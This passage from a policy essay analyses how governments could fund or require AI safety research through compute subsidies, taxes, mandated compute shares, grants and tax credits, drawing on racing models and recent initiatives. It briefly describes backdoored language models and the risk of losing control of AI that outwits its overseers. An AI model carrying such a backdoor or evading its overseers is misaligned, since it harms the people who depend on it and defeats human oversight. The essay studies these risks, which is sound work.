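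No one seems to have measured *θ* for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which larger language models became more harmless at about the same rate as they became more helpful, which would favor cheap compute. But avoiding harmful answers is much easier than controlling a system that can outwit the people overseeing it. For some products, *θ* might be negative, because customers won't buy a self-driving car that performs well but crashes. A tax on compute could therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI while making ordinary products less reliable.

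The model has other limits. No developer can enter or leave the race, and compute is the only input, although safety research also needs skilled people. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically.

### Making compute cheaper for one developer

A government could subsidize compute for one developer instead of lowering the price for everyone. Cloud companies already offer favored customers special terms, as Microsoft has done for OpenAI.

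In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer brings the risk close to zero. With almost free compute, that developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can no longer compete. It then has little to gain from more performance and can use its compute for safety. This result assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A developer that also wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake would keep using compute to improve performance, and some risk would remain.

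A smaller subsidy can increase the risk unless *θ* is low. It pays for more performance but leaves the rivals close enough to keep racing. A government that planned a huge subsidy but ran out of money halfway might leave the world in more danger than if it had done nothing.

Choosing whom to subsidize is also difficult. Jensen and colleagues consider a leader that turns compute into performance twice as efficiently as its rival, and a government that can halve the price of compute for one of them. If *θ* is low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is safer than helping the leader, because a developer that falls further behind cuts corners to keep up. If *θ* is higher, helping the leader is safer because a longer lead reduces the pressure on it. If *θ* is very high, subsidizing neither is best.

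Subsidizing the more cautious developer can also backfire. If one developer expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does, a subsidy makes the cautious developer more competitive, and its rival responds by neglecting safety. The cautious developer's own safety spending may not make up for this. Subsidizing the reckless developer is sometimes safer, because it then faces less pressure to compete, while its cautious rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. In one of the paper's examples, subsidizing the reckless developer is safer at every value of *θ* tested.

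The intuitive choice, helping the more cautious developer, is right in a more extreme case, where the other developer wrongly thinks that safety is trivially easy and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the developers' beliefs differ only a little, it may again be safer to help the less cautious one. A government would have trouble telling these cases apart, since every applicant for cheap compute will claim to be cautious.

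The subsidy that nearly eliminates the risk also creates something close to a monopoly. The model includes accidents but not the possibility that the winner abuses its power, for example by charging very high prices or dictating terms to governments. If the government chose the wrong developer, the mistake would be hard to reverse once the others had fallen behind.

A discount on compute would also be expensive. Paying half of Anthropic's compute bill, for example, would cost about $9bn a year, even if the discount didn't lead the company to buy more. That is five times what philanthropic funders of AI safety expected to give in 2026. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer a discount in return for a promised level of safety, such as a fixed share of compute for safety research. That seems a better use of public money than an unconditional discount.

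### When there are too many developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the effect of extra resources depends on how many developers are racing. In their model, developers compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more developers, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

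When the number of developers exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In a made-up example, two developers are racing to build AGI, which has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each of them $150bn. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains $100bn. Even the winner can therefore expect to lose $25bn. But a developer that drops out while its rival continues can expect to lose $75bn, because a catastrophe would still harm it. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, it can expect to lose only $50bn. Both would be better off if nobody built AGI, but neither gains by dropping out on its own.

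*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds a similar situation in a different model and calls it the "suicide region". In an interview with Gilson, Jones says real developers reason in much the same way. They think slowing down won't remove the danger, so they might as well take part and try to be safer than the others.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each developer more resources always speeds up AGI. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer developers than the critical number, because they put enough of the extra resources into safety, but more dangerous when there are more. A tax that takes resources away from every developer could therefore increase the risk in a small industry and reduce it in a crowded one. The critical number presumably depends on how much developers value winning and how much they fear a catastrophe, so a government can't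 find it by counting companies.

In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the remaining ones enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. The paper finds that such consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. It would also concentrate power, though less than subsidizing a single winner would, and require an exception to the usual policy of promoting competition.

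The paper also considers a public developer that puts safety before speed. A developer that credibly commits to moving slowly gives its rivals less reason to hurry, so they become more cautious too, even though it adds another competitor to a crowded race. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond only weakly when one developer slows down alone. A public developer could also lose its caution if the government funding it began to see AGI as a race against other countries.

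### Choosing what to tax

Jones raises the possibility of a GPU tax, which even at a low rate would bring in a lot of money relative to AI safety funding. A 10% tax on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending, at its level in the first half of 2026, would bring in about $1.8bn a year, roughly as much as all the philanthropic giving to AI safety expected for 2026.

Nobody can measure a catastrophic risk well enough to tax it directly, so the government has to tax something else. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) recommends choosing a tax base (what is taxed) that officials can verify and that fits the purpose of the tax. The table compares the main tax bases that could fund or encourage safety.

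| Tax base | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New computing capacity, whatever its use | Misses chips that developers already own |
| Purchases of data center compute | Training and running models | Misses companies with their own data centers, unless it covers internal use |
| Data center electricity | Training, running models and internal research | Also falls on computing unrelated to AI |
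| Large training runs | The work most likely to create new dangers | Developers can reorganize their work to stay below the threshold |
| Tokens | Customers' use of models | Misses training and internal research |
| Revenue or profit | Commercial success | Misses developers that race without earning much |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and many developers charge customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for taxing tokens, mainly to replace the tax revenue that governments would lose if AI took people's jobs. They would tax only final consumers so that the tax doesn't discourage AI development. This makes the tax a poor way to slow capability research, because it would not apply to the training, research and internal use that make up about two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending.

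Irwin and colleagues object to taxing computing operations instead, because efficiency improvements would erode the tax. If a developer learns to produce the same text with half the computation, it pays half the tax, although the text has the same economic value. The objection also applies to a tax meant to reflect danger, since a developer that needs half as much compute to train an equally dangerous model would pay half as much. A compute tax also rewards research into training powerful models with less compute, which could help less careful developers catch up.

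A tax on large training runs would spare most small companies and universities. The EU's AI Act already uses the amount of training compute as a rough sign of a model's capability and risk. But Faivre and Cen warn that developers will restructure their work around a threshold. The government can reduce this problem by taxing only the part of a run above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is $100m of compute and the rate is 20%. If the tax applied to the whole run, a developer would owe nothing on a run costing $99m but $20.2m on one costing $101m. If it applied only to the excess, the developer would owe $0.2m on the $101m run.

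A small charge on each hour that an advanced chip runs in a data center looks like the best compromise for raising money. It covers both training and use and can include companies that own their chips. Faivre and Cen point out that internal use has no market price, so the government would have to charge per unit rather than as a percentage of the bill. It could set a different charge for each type of chip.

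Exempting compute used for safety research from the tax would avoid the 13% cost increase in the two-developer example, but it would also give developers a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety tests, and expect companies to game the tests. It is simpler to tax all compute at the same rate and return the money as research funding, whose recipients have to describe the work they intend to do.

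### Relocation and small companies

Developers can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another, so a tax on training compute may push data centers abroad without slowing development. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative companies tend to move to countries with lower tax rates. The tax bases most closely connected to dangerous research are therefore among the easiest to move. A tax on customers' use is harder to avoid because the customers stay where they are.

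A country with a large market could try to get around this by taxing a share of each developer's worldwide training compute. If a developer made a fifth of its sales there, it would pay tax on a fifth of its compute wherever its data centers were, so moving them would not lower the tax. But the government would need reliable records from abroad and might face retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs on countries that taxed its digital companies in a similar way. They think a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.

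Countries that produce advanced chips could also tax them. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tariff or export fee on AI chips. An export fee would affect developers abroad too, at least until they found another supplier.

The tax can hurt small companies that don't owe it, because cloud providers may pass it on through higher prices. A tax on only rented compute would also favor the largest developers, which can build their own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would exempt companies below a certain revenue. That protects most small businesses, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded new developer may train powerful models before it sells anything. A threshold based on compute would be more suitable.

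Faivre and Cen add that a tax on every kind of training could discourage companies from adapting existing models to their own needs. Adapting a model can make a product safer, so a hospital that wants to reduce a model's medical errors should not have to pay the same kind of tax as a developer building a new generation of AI. A high enough threshold would exempt the hospital and most academic safety researchers, who also have to buy compute.

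### Reserving the revenue for safety research

The 20% tax in the two-developer example raised the probability of catastrophe from 9.0% to 9.5%. Suppose the developers together buy $50bn of compute, so that the tax raises $10bn, and all the revenue pays for safety research at untaxed prices. The developers then stop funding safety research themselves, but the public research more than replaces theirs, and the probability falls to 8.0%. In this example, a modest tax that doesn't slow capability research is therefore worth having only if enough of the revenue goes to safety.

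Most current American proposals would spend the money on something else. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a plan to spend it on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, partly to help families with electricity bills (Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). Senator Bernie Sanders would make large AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund. The fund would make yearly payments to every resident, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

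Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Ron Wyden that would tax the gross receipts of data center services and remove several tax breaks for data center investments. These tax breaks include the research credit, so the draft could make some safety research more expensive if it applies to the computers used for experiments. A narrower proposal would stop AI data centers from deducting equipment costs early, which would raise an estimated $29.9bn over ten years, or about $3bn a year. By comparison, Faivre and Cen report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received at most $10m in 2026.

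Safety research is unlikely to get much of the money unless the law reserves a share for it, because there are so many other uses for it. Faivre and Cen cite as examples American fuel taxes, which pay for highways, and fees on tobacco companies, which help pay for tobacco regulation. A reserved share would also make funding steadier than annual budget negotiations, so research groups could hire people for several years.

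Reserving the tax revenue for research also has disadvantages. The amount a tax raises has no particular connection to the amount worth spending. If the tax drives developers abroad, the research budget shrinks even though the danger remains the same. Researchers who depend on a tax on compute would also have a financial interest in the industry's growth, which could make them less willing to recommend slowing it down.

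Legislators can also use reserved revenue to replace money they were already spending. If a government spends $500m a year on safety research from general taxation, then reserves $800m from a compute tax and cancels the earlier $500m, the research budget grows by only $300m.

A government could avoid some of these problems by setting the research budget first, paying for as much of it as possible with the compute tax, and covering any shortfall from general funds. If the budget were $2bn and the tax raised $3bn, the government could spend the remaining $1bn on other things. If the tax raised only $1bn, the other $1bn would come from general funds.

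## Requiring developers to reserve compute for safety

A government can require developers to do safety research instead of paying them for it. The simplest such rule sets a minimum share of each developer's compute for safety research. It needs no public research budget, but the developer's owners may earn less, and its customers may get less service or pay more for it. If the compute comes out of capability research, everyone also waits longer for better AI.

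### What a requirement costs developers

In the two-developer example, the developers together spend $4.5bn on safety research if nobody intervenes. The table shows what happens if a law makes them spend more and they split the cost equally. Like the original example, the table leaves out the race.

| Required total spending | Catastrophe probability | Extra cost to the developers | Fall in the developers' expected loss |
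|---|---|---|---|
| $18.3bn | 7.0% | $13.9bn | $20bn |
| $36.3bn | 5.8% | $31.9bn | $31.9bn |
| $96.6bn | 5.04% | $92.1bn | $39.6bn |

The smallest requirement has the same effect as a binding agreement between the developers, and both gain from it. They break even when the requirement reaches about $36bn, which achieves about four fifths of the risk reduction the world would want. Above that they lose money, and at $96.6bn they are more than $52bn worse off than without the law, so they have good reason to lobby against it or move abroad. Under the 99% subsidy, taxpayers would pay $95.6bn of that $96.6bn.

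A requirement also controls the amount of research but not its quality. A developer that sees the rule as a nuisance can meet it with experiments that use many chips and few researchers, even if a small team with a good idea would learn more.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

A developer that must do more safety research can take the compute from its customers or from capability research. Gan's paper on compute allocation compares the losses from each choice. In his scenario, a developer starts with 45% of its compute serving customers, 50% in capability research and 5% in safety research. As in his racing model, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. A regulator wants the lowest possible probability of catastrophe without delaying any capability by more than twelve months. The regulator also limits how much service customers lose, in the main case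 to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

Taking the compute from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each one arrives. In Gan's main comparison, a unit of compute taken from capability research therefore lowers the hazard by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. However, taking compute from research also extends the takeoff period by about three days for each percentage point of compute. Capability research stops when that period ends and its compute goes to customers, so they wait longer for it.

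How much customers lose from that wait depends on how much of the freed compute they could use. The table shows how far the cumulative hazard falls for each 1% of takeoff-period services they lose.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Customers can use all the freed compute | Customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Capability research | 0.019 | 0.035 |

In the first case, customers end up with 95% of all compute after the takeoff period, so taking the safety compute from them is cheaper. In the second, they stay at 45%, and capability research is the cheaper source. The two sources cost the same when customers end up with 63.5%, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Safety compute should come from capability research below this threshold and from customers above it. The threshold is different from the 64% that Gan compares with Anthropic's accounts,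 which is capability research's share of compute during the takeoff period.

The threshold depends heavily on how much customers value additional compute. Gan assumes that the value of their services grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute is worth twice as much. If it grew only with the fourth root, the threshold would be 240%, and capability research would be the cheaper source whatever customers could use. With the power of three quarters, the threshold would be 43%, and customers would be the cheaper source in both cases. Gan cites estimates of short-run demand for tokens that imply additional compute is worth even less than it would be under the fourth root. These estimates favor taking compute from capability research, though customers' long-run demand may differ.

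### Why larger requirements should slow research

The case for taking compute from capability research gets stronger as the regulator lets customers lose more service, because customers value each remaining unit of compute more when they have less of it. Customers can still have 35.2% of compute when the limit on lost service is 11.5%, but they could be left with 4.3% when the limit is 69.1%. Taking another percentage point of compute from them would then hurt them nearly three times as much. The loss from slowing capability research does not grow in the same way.

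The funding threshold therefore rises with the share of services that customers may lose, reaching 95% at a limit of 30.2% and 106.5% at a limit of 34.5%. Customers can't have more than 100% of compute, so at the higher limit capability research is always the cheaper source.

### Why early spending protects more

Safety knowledge lowers the hazard from the time it is gained until the end of the takeoff period, so research in the first month helps for longer than research in the last. Reserving compute early also takes less service away from customers. The developer's compute doubles every six months and its models improve, so 1% of compute would provide much less service in the first month than in the last.

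If the developer spends a constant 14.8% of compute on safety, taking all of the increase from compute that would otherwise serve customers, the catastrophe probability falls from 75% to 57.7%. The best schedule Gan finds starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and falls to 5% by about month 15. It reduces service to customers by the same amount as the constant share but lowers the probability to 51%. A simpler schedule, which spends 25.8% on safety for about the first twelve months and 5% afterwards, lowers it to 52.1%.

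The next table compares the best schedules Gan finds for different limits on lost services.

| Services customers may lose | Only customers give up compute | Research may too, and customers can use all the freed compute | Research may too, and customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With the smallest limit, where the compute comes from hardly affects the result, as long as the spending comes early. A regulator could therefore start with a modest requirement and let developers choose the source.

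The advantage of early spending is partly due to an assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. By month 18 the developer has eight times as much compute, but in the model it still learns no more per month from a 10% share than it did at the start. If developers learn more from larger experiments, early spending has less of an advantage, though it still protects more of the period.

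### What the risk figures assume

Gan also runs the main case with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which early spending lowers to 14%. The scenarios assume both starting probabilities, and several assumptions behind the improvement favor safety research.

The first is the productivity of safety research. Gan chooses a value at which a twelve-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgment of what strict regulation could achieve, and Gan chose to treat that regulation as a pause. If safety research were half as productive and the underlying dangers were the same, the probability at full speed would be 93.5%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower it only to 88.4%. At a quarter of the productivity, the same share would lower it from 97.9% to 96.8%.

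Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger instead continues from its final level and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe is above 99% with the same constant share. Finally, he models the regulation of one developer and assumes that its rivals do not respond, although his racing model suggests that developers would speed up if they all had to do more safety research.

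### Proposals and pledges

In a 2024 article in *Science*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share is more than five times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety in its sample week, though "ethical use" covers more than safety research.

In Gan's scenario, a third of research compute would be 18.3% of all compute. If all of it went to safety research, and the added safety compute was taken from capability research, his equations give a catastrophe probability of about 47% and a delay of just under two months. Customers would lose more than 11.5% of their services because of the delay. The proposal is therefore ambitious compared with current spending but wouldn't slow development much.

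In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of compute for transparent safety research and for customers. The customer minimum would stop a developer from taking all of its safety compute from customers. If a law reserved 45% of compute for customers and 15% for safety, capability research could use at most 40%, so the law would also limit how much compute developers could put into racing. The proposal would also limit which models developers may use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk.

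In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20% of its compute to alignment over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised amount.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the reserved compute would have become a smaller share of its total every year, because the pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a developer's compute doubles every year, 20% of its 2023 compute is only 2.5% of its 2026 compute. A legal requirement should reserve a share of current compute and make developers report it regularly.

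### Checking compliance

An inspector would first have to find out how much compute a developer has, which is the easy part because chips and data centers are hard to hide. Gan cites earlier work showing that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

Safety research involves both training and running models, so the distinction between the two doesn't identify it. Developers train experimental models to study how they go wrong, and run finished models to test them for dangerous abilities. Running a model can also be capability research, if the model is writing code for its successor.

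The main difficulty is distinguishing safety research from capability research, since a method such as RLHF can make a model both safer and more useful. Both kinds of research use the same chips and electricity, so an inspector would have to read the research plan and look at what the developer did with the results, which requires expertise and access to confidential work. A developer might also relabel capability research as safety research to meet the requirement.

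In Gan's model, genuine safety research that also advances capabilities does little harm directly. If each unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does, a constant safety share of 14.5% leaves a catastrophe probability of 58.7%, compared with 58.1% without the overlap. The larger problem is that the regulator sets the requirement too low. The overlap brings better models to customers sooner, so the developer could do more safety research without exceeding the limit on lost services. A regulator who knew this could lower the probability by another 5.4 percentage points.

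Uncertainty about how productive safety research is matters much less. In every case Gan tests where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the share a regulator would choose in advance under the 11.5% limit comes within 0.15 points of the best constant share. So regulators don't have to wait for better productivity estimates before setting a constant share. They would do better to pay for inspectors who can judge what the research is for.

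A schedule that starts high and falls later is harder to enforce. Gan suggests changing the required shares when AI reaches an observable capability milestone. But a developer that wants its compute back has a reason to claim the milestone too early, so somebody else should decide when it has been reached.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It sets no minimum for safety research, in compute or in money, and no penalties. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, each company commits to four layers of oversight:

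- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

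Under the accord, the companies agree to meet to develop standards, but it doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe one way of testing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

In early December, the companies agreed to deadlines for these commitments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to forming the internal teams and hiring auditors by the end of 2026, and to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will aim for their board committees to meet by the same date.

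Most of the money spent on these measures will pay for applying precautions, not for research. The measures could also affect companies that didn't sign. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people expect of a reasonable company.

If a government later required a minimum safety share, the same external auditors could check compliance. They would have to find out how each company divides its compute and whether its safety work also advances capabilities. Anthropic, at least, would first have to keep better records of how it uses its compute.

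## Paying for the work: grants, contracts and tax credits

A legal minimum for safety research affects only developers with large amounts of compute. Many of the universities, charities and small companies that study AI safety have little compute to reserve and need outside funding. Governments usually provide it as push funding, which pays for research regardless of the results and so suits questions whose answers nobody can describe in advance.

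| Form of push funding | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open grant | Unclear questions, where researchers know better than the funder what to try | The funder can't easily tell an honest failure from wasted effort |
| Contract | A task the funder can describe, such as building a particular test | The contractor delivers what the contract specifies, even if that turns out to be useless |
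| Public laboratory | Work that needs state secrets or confidential access to models | It takes years to build and competes with companies for staff |
| Matching funds | Research inside a company that would also benefit others | The company may have paid for it anyway |
| Tax credit | Research inside many companies, without choosing among them | Companies decide what to claim as safety research |

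A public laboratory should test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the work needs experts with security clearances and could be dangerous to publish. An open grant would be better for finding out whether a model's internal activity reveals that it is lying, because nobody knows which approach will work.

### Open grants

The largest recent test of open grants is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with about £15m. Other governments, charities and companies have since brought the total to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

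Researchers from 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. In one project, the non-profit LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In another, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

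AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes grants that usually range from £50,000 to £1m and are open to universities, non-profits and companies. Reviewers judge whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, original and likely to produce something others can use, and whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with a researcher assigned by AISI, and a separate panel then assesses them. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after seeing reports on agreed milestones, and will pay one installment in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects public money but is difficult for small groups that have to pay salaries before the grant arrives.

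Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft therefore have some influence over research that might criticize their products. The guidance doesn't say how much weight their scores carry, so AISI should publish that along with its decisions.

AISI announced the grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge their results. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round was due to open that summer. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, while promising other academic grants. A mathematician deciding whether to move into alignment research needs to know that there will still be funding in three years, which one round followed by a gap doesn't assure.

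The US National Science Foundation took a narrower approach in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, a $20m partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The foundation asked applicants to state precisely what safety guarantee a system would have and to support it with rigorous evidence. This requirement suits a self-driving car better than a general-purpose model whose possible failures nobody has listed. The foundation announced $10.9m of awards in 2023. The call for proposals had only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024.

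Philanthropic funders tend to move faster. In the autumn of 2026, the Astralis Foundation offered about $10m through its call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2m. It expected the first application form to take less than an hour and promised a final decision within eight weeks. The call was for work on what countries other than the US and China can do about AI, which would not count as technical safety research, but a government could copy the short form and the deadline.

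The best evidence on what research grants achieve comes from other fields. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, so she could compare companies just above the cut-off with otherwise similar companies just below it. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. It also increased patents and revenue. Second-stage grants of about $1m had much weaker effects.

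Howell concludes that the early money helped companies build prototypes and prove that their ideas worked. For AI safety, this supports making many small first grants, then larger ones to the projects with the best results. But she measured commercial outcomes, and a safety method may be valuable without ever attracting an investor. Some safety experiments also cost more than $150,000.

### When the plan goes out of date

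Contracts and large directed programs depend on the funder choosing the right task. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has had to revise its choice in *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m program to build mathematical tools for proving that AI systems and the software they write behave as specified.

ARIA originally planned to give £18m to one non-profit to develop the machine learning for the program. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would have worked toward technical milestones from early 2026 to the end of 2027 and reported to ARIA quarterly. ARIA cancelled the award in late 2025. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the decision to rapid progress at the leading developers, which made building tools for existing AI more useful than training a specialized system.

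ARIA then dropped a second round of funding for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials, though teams already working on these could finish their projects. Its updated May 2026 plan concentrates on cybersecurity, and ARIA is asking teams to build critical software with proofs of security that a computer can check. According to its latest call, these teams will work in eight-week sprints while another team tries to break what they build. ARIA reviews applications quarterly and may fund nobody in a given quarter. The first decisions under this arrangement are due on 30 November 2026.

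Cancelling the £18m award was probably cheaper than spending two years on a system that commercial models would soon overtake. Short contracts also suit software verification, because a computer can check the proof, but they wouldn't suit a university that has to promise a doctoral student several years of funding. The change moved the program closer to ordinary software security, so not all of the £59m should count as funding for AI safety research.

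### Public laboratories

AISI also does its own research, with more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120m for it in October 2026. That is several times the size of the Alignment Project, though much of it will presumably pay for testing models.

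Public laboratories can also ask companies for resources that are hard to buy. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100m of public money and up to £200m in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute compute, model credits, access to their most capable models and technical help. These commitments may cost the companies much less than £200m if they value the credits at their usual prices. The lab will start by working on outbreak detection and vaccines, so little of its work is AI safety research as defined here, but a safety laboratory could use the same arrangement.

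### Tax credits and matching funds

A tax credit can help pay for the safety research that developers do on their own unreleased models, which grants to universities and public laboratories do not fund. The company deducts a share of its research spending from its tax bill, so each further experiment costs it less.

Ordinary research tax credits apply equally to safety and capabilities research. At a company like Anthropic, where safety work uses a small share of research compute, an ordinary credit would mostly pay for making AI more powerful. Trout cites proposals for tax incentives specific to AI safety and security, including Eyal and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2024).

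The two-developer example shows what a 20% safety credit might do. In the last row, each developer also claims the $1.85bn it spends on product filters as safety research.

| Policy | Safety research | Catastrophe probability | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | $4.5bn | 9.0% | $0 |
| Credit on all safety research | $8.9bn | 8.2% | $1.8bn |
| Credit only on research above the original $4.5bn | $8.9bn | 8.2% | $0.9bn |
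| Credit on all safety research and relabeled product filters | $8.9bn | 8.2% | $2.5bn |

A credit on only additional research costs half as much as a credit on all research because the government doesn't pay for what developers were already doing. But it needs a reliable baseline, which should stay fixed so that spending more now doesn't reduce later credits. One version of the US research credit, for example, pays 14% of a company's research spending above half its average over the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents now but raises that average, which reduces the next three years' credits by 7 cents in total.

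*Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2016) provides good evidence that companies respond to tax credits. In 2008 the UK doubled the asset limit for its more generous research tax relief, from €43m to €86m. The economists compared companies just below the new limit with those just above it, based on their assets before the change, which companies couldn't have adjusted to qualify. A 1% fall in the after-tax price of research increased spending on it by about 2.6%. They estimate that without the tax relief, British business research would have been around 10% lower between 2006 and 2011. Patents also increased, so companies weren't merely relabeling other costs as research.

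The response in the two-developer example is slightly stronger, at about 3.1% for each 1% fall in price. Even the British figure may be too high for a leading AI developer, because a developer that can raise billions has less need of a tax refund than the companies near the limit. Those companies were much smaller, and the paper suggests that many had trouble raising money.

Relabeling can also be a serious problem. The UK tax authority estimated that about a quarter of what it paid out under the scheme for small and medium companies in 2020–21 went to error or fraud. A safety credit would be even harder to police, since companies could also claim it for capability research. Loss-making developers owe no tax to set the credit against, so the government would have to pay them in cash.

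Matching funds avoid some of these problems because an official reads the proposal before the government pays. If the government covers half the cost of a project, the company pays the rest, so it has a reason to choose projects it finds useful. In return, the government can require the company to publish the results. For a few large developers, matching funds look better than a tax credit, which makes more sense when there are too many companies for officials to deal with individually.

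### Scarce people, models and chips

A larger budget doesn't necessarily produce much more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee compared American scientists' pay with federal research spending over several decades. Most research spending goes on pay, and training new scientists takes years, so part of any increase goes to higher pay for existing scientists. He found that ignoring this could make research policy look 30% to 50% more effective than it is.

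On the rough figures used earlier, 600 technical safety researchers cost $150m a year. If a government added another $150m a year and pay didn't change, the field could grow to 1,200 people. If pay rose by 40%, the combined $300m would employ only about 860. Companies and charities that received no subsidy would also have to pay their researchers more.

The shortage may be less severe than it looks from these numbers. AISI received more than 800 applications, many from outside the small group of specialists, and shortlisted 41 proposals that it didn't fund. Funding those 41 at the average grant of about £450,000 would have cost a little over £18m. Some were presumably weak, and someone would have had to supervise all the projects. But the next few tens of millions of pounds could probably pay for real research, and a larger program should spend part of its money on fellowships that bring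 in mathematicians, economists and machine learning engineers.

Access to models is harder to buy. An outside researcher can send questions to a commercial model but usually can't inspect its internal activity or retrain it. In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues propose requiring developers to publish a small version of each leading model, trained on the same data and with 0.5% to 5% of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They cite an experiment with a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input. A correction learned on a model with half a billion parameters also worked on models three and six times larger, cutting the backdoor's success rate from almost 100% to under 5%.

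Those larger models are still tiny compared with the leading commercial ones, and some dangers may appear only in systems capable of planning them. The paper's estimate of about $93,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters also looks too low. It includes 5,700 hours of chip time for training, but Meta reported about 1.46 million for its Llama 3.1 model of that size. At the paper's hourly price, that would cost nearly $18m, although a developer could save money by using less training data. A government could pay for a few such models a year, and many research groups could use each one.

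Even when grant holders can inspect a model, compute limits what they can do with it. At the same hourly price, the Alignment Project's maximum grant of £1m would rent about a dozen advanced chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. AISI therefore offers compute as well as cash, and DIGIT reported that up to £5m of cloud computing credits would be available. Credits are useful for experiments, but they tie researchers to one supplier and can't be used to pay students.

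### Automated researchers

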